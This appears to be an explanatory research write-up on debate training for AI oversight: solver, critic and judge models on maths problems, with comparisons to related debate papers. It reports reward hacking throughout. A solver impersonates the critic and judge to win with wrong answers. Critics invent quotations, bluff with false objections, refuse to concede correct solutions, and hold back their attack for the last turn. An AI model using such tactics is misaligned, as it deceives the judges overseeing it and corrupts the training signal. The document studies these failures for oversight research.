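The solver trained without a critic could write as much as it wanted, and some of what it wrote was praise for itself. On a problem about the number of orders in which a secretary might type the letters that remain after lunch, it answered 128 instead of the correct 704. After its argument, it added imaginary comments from the critic and the judge, such as "Bob can't find flaws", and predicted an easy win. The judge accepted the solution. About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the whole run, the judge's responses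 shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Limiting the length of the solver's steps did not solve this problem. In a separate experiment without a critic, the team told the solver to write its solution in numbered steps and limited the characters in each, which should make the steps easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and eventually fell faster. The team speculates that following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

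### When the critic has no word limit

The critic has a built-in advantage in the AB protocol because it speaks last and responds to a solution that can no longer change, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection.

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer. The critic soon won on almost all problems, which the team attributes to the judge's preference for longer text, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

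Many of the critic's wins must have been dishonest, because the model could already solve nearly two thirds of the problems when training began. These dishonest wins probably also explain the collapse. The solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, and that difference disappears if the critic defeats both.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words restored the balance between solver and critic. Peak accuracy was similar at all three, and there were too few runs to show which limit is best. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and could still occasionally dominate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. The team reports no runs with a limit above 150 words, so it is unclear how long a critique can be before accuracy collapses.

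In mathematics, a short critique can be enough to expose a wrong answer. One problem asks for the smallest possible value of an expression, and the solver's answer was about 15.86, less than 1% below the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that the solver had relied on a value that was impossible because it gave only one real solution to an equation that needed three positive ones. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

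The critic can still bluff under a word limit. When the solver gave a correct and complete solution to a logarithm problem, the critic invented a contradiction in the solver's treatment of a special case. This time the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even though its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. The critic lost reward whenever the verdict went to the solver, so it learned not to concede. A rule that relies on a losing debater to resign would have the same problem.

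The team concedes that a word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to understand it. With a limit, fewer right solutions lose to a long-winded attack, but more wrong ones may survive because the critic runs out of words. The team doesn't report how often wrong solutions survived for this reason.

A related test shows that a critic can recognize a correct solution and still fail to convince the judge. The team kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict. It does not report whether longer critiques would have helped.

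### Adding a rebuttal

A critic can raise a false objection in one sentence, and the AB protocol ends before the solver can answer it. The ABA protocol adds a turn for the solver to reply. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, the extra turn had no benefit, apparently because one critique was already enough to keep the verdicts reliable.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The verdicts now stayed more reliable with a critique than without one, and adding a rebuttal made them more reliable still. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the solver trained by the weakened judge became almost as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge without a rebuttal.

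During training in the AB protocol, the critic routinely fooled the weakened judge by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. In the ABA protocol, the solver used its rebuttal to write in capital letters and make accusations against the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

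In one of these debates, the solver correctly answered a problem about two numbers for which $x^y = y^x$. The critic couldn't name a mistake and only urged the judge to look carefully at one part of the calculation. The solver replied that this part was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

The rebuttal lets the solver answer the critique and also gives it the last word, which the critic would otherwise have. Some of the improvement might come from the solver having the last word, since the solver is right more than half the time. Having the solver write its second turn without seeing the critique would show how much answering the critique contributes.

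In an earlier training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, replies didn't help the judge. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, and argued for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge hadn't read. Training them to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, a gain not found in a 2023 attempt at debate training. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

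The debates had two turns, and the debaters could respond to each other only in the second. Yet judges were just as accurate with debaters trained for a single turn. In another comparison, the judge read side by side the speeches of two consultants who had not seen each other's work. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore seems to come from the judge reading the case for both answers, and little from the replies.

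The difference in tasks may explain why a rebuttal helped only in the DeepMind experiment. A judge who hasn't read the story needs quotations from it, and a debater can supply them in its opening turn. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words as they had before training. The weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment could already see the whole solution but needed help deciding whether an objection to it was sound.

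### A critic that saves its attack for the last turn

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a concurrent debate training experiment. In that experiment, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, but the solver still became more accurate.

| | DeepMind experiment | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, and the model could already solve most of them |
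| Private reasoning | As long as the debater wants | At most 768 tokens, or somewhat over 500 words |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic in AB, solver in ABA | Critic |
| Reliability of the verdicts | Lasted much longer than without a critic | Fell during training |

In the longer version of the concurrent experiment, the solver could answer the first critique, but the critic then spoke again. The critic learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. This tactic uses the last-mover advantage from the theory of feature debate, and the critic learned it because it won debates. As a result, the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

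The solver can improve despite these dishonest wins if right solutions still do better than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so a right solution earns 0.6 more reward on average. The critic then learns to attack everything, and the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most right solutions now lose, but a right solution still earns 0.25 more on average than a wrong one. The incentive disappears only when the critic wins nearly every time, as it did in DeepMind's experiments without a word limit.

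The DeepMind team emphasises the difficulty of the problems. It thinks the other researchers had to restrict their model's private reasoning because the model would otherwise have had little left to learn. This may be part of the explanation, but the experiments also used different models, critique lengths and speaking orders, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

### What mathematics leaves out

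A single decisive error is enough to refute a solution to a math problem, and a critic can often describe it in 100 words. A word limit does more harm when the case against a false answer consists of many small points.

The painting that looks like a forgery is such a case. Suppose the solver wrongly claims that it is a forgery and presents all five oddities. The critic has forty small details that suggest the painting is genuine, and needs ten words for each. With a limit of 150 words, it can mention only fifteen, and the judge ends up assigning a 22% probability to "genuine". The critic would need 200 words to reach even odds. A limit that worked well in the mathematics experiment would therefore let the dishonest solver win this debate.

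Removing the limit would let the critic present all forty details, but a dishonest critic could fill the same space with forty weak or invented ones. A judge who favours longer text can't tell whether a critique is long because it gives many good reasons or because the critic padded it.

With mathematics problems, the experimenter can check the answers to see whether a word limit helps. Without known answers, a critic that wins almost every debate would still look suspicious, but smaller imbalances would be hard to detect. If the critic wins 60% of debates, the solver might be wrong 60% of the time, or the critic might be bluffing. The DeepMind team suggests estimating the truth in such cases with a more powerful model that is not used in training. That check is only as reliable as the stronger model, which might also favour long critiques.

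A judge can also check a doubtful mathematical claim by redoing the calculation. The team expects persuasive but false arguments to be much harder to recognise on questions that involve opinion or have no agreed answer.

Researchers could test part of this while still using questions with known answers. They could write mysteries in which many weak clues point to the culprit and a few striking ones point to someone else, then train critics under several word limits. If short limits keep honest critics from explaining the evidence, the judge should accept fewer false accusations as the limit rises, at least until critiques are long enough for padding to mislead the judge.
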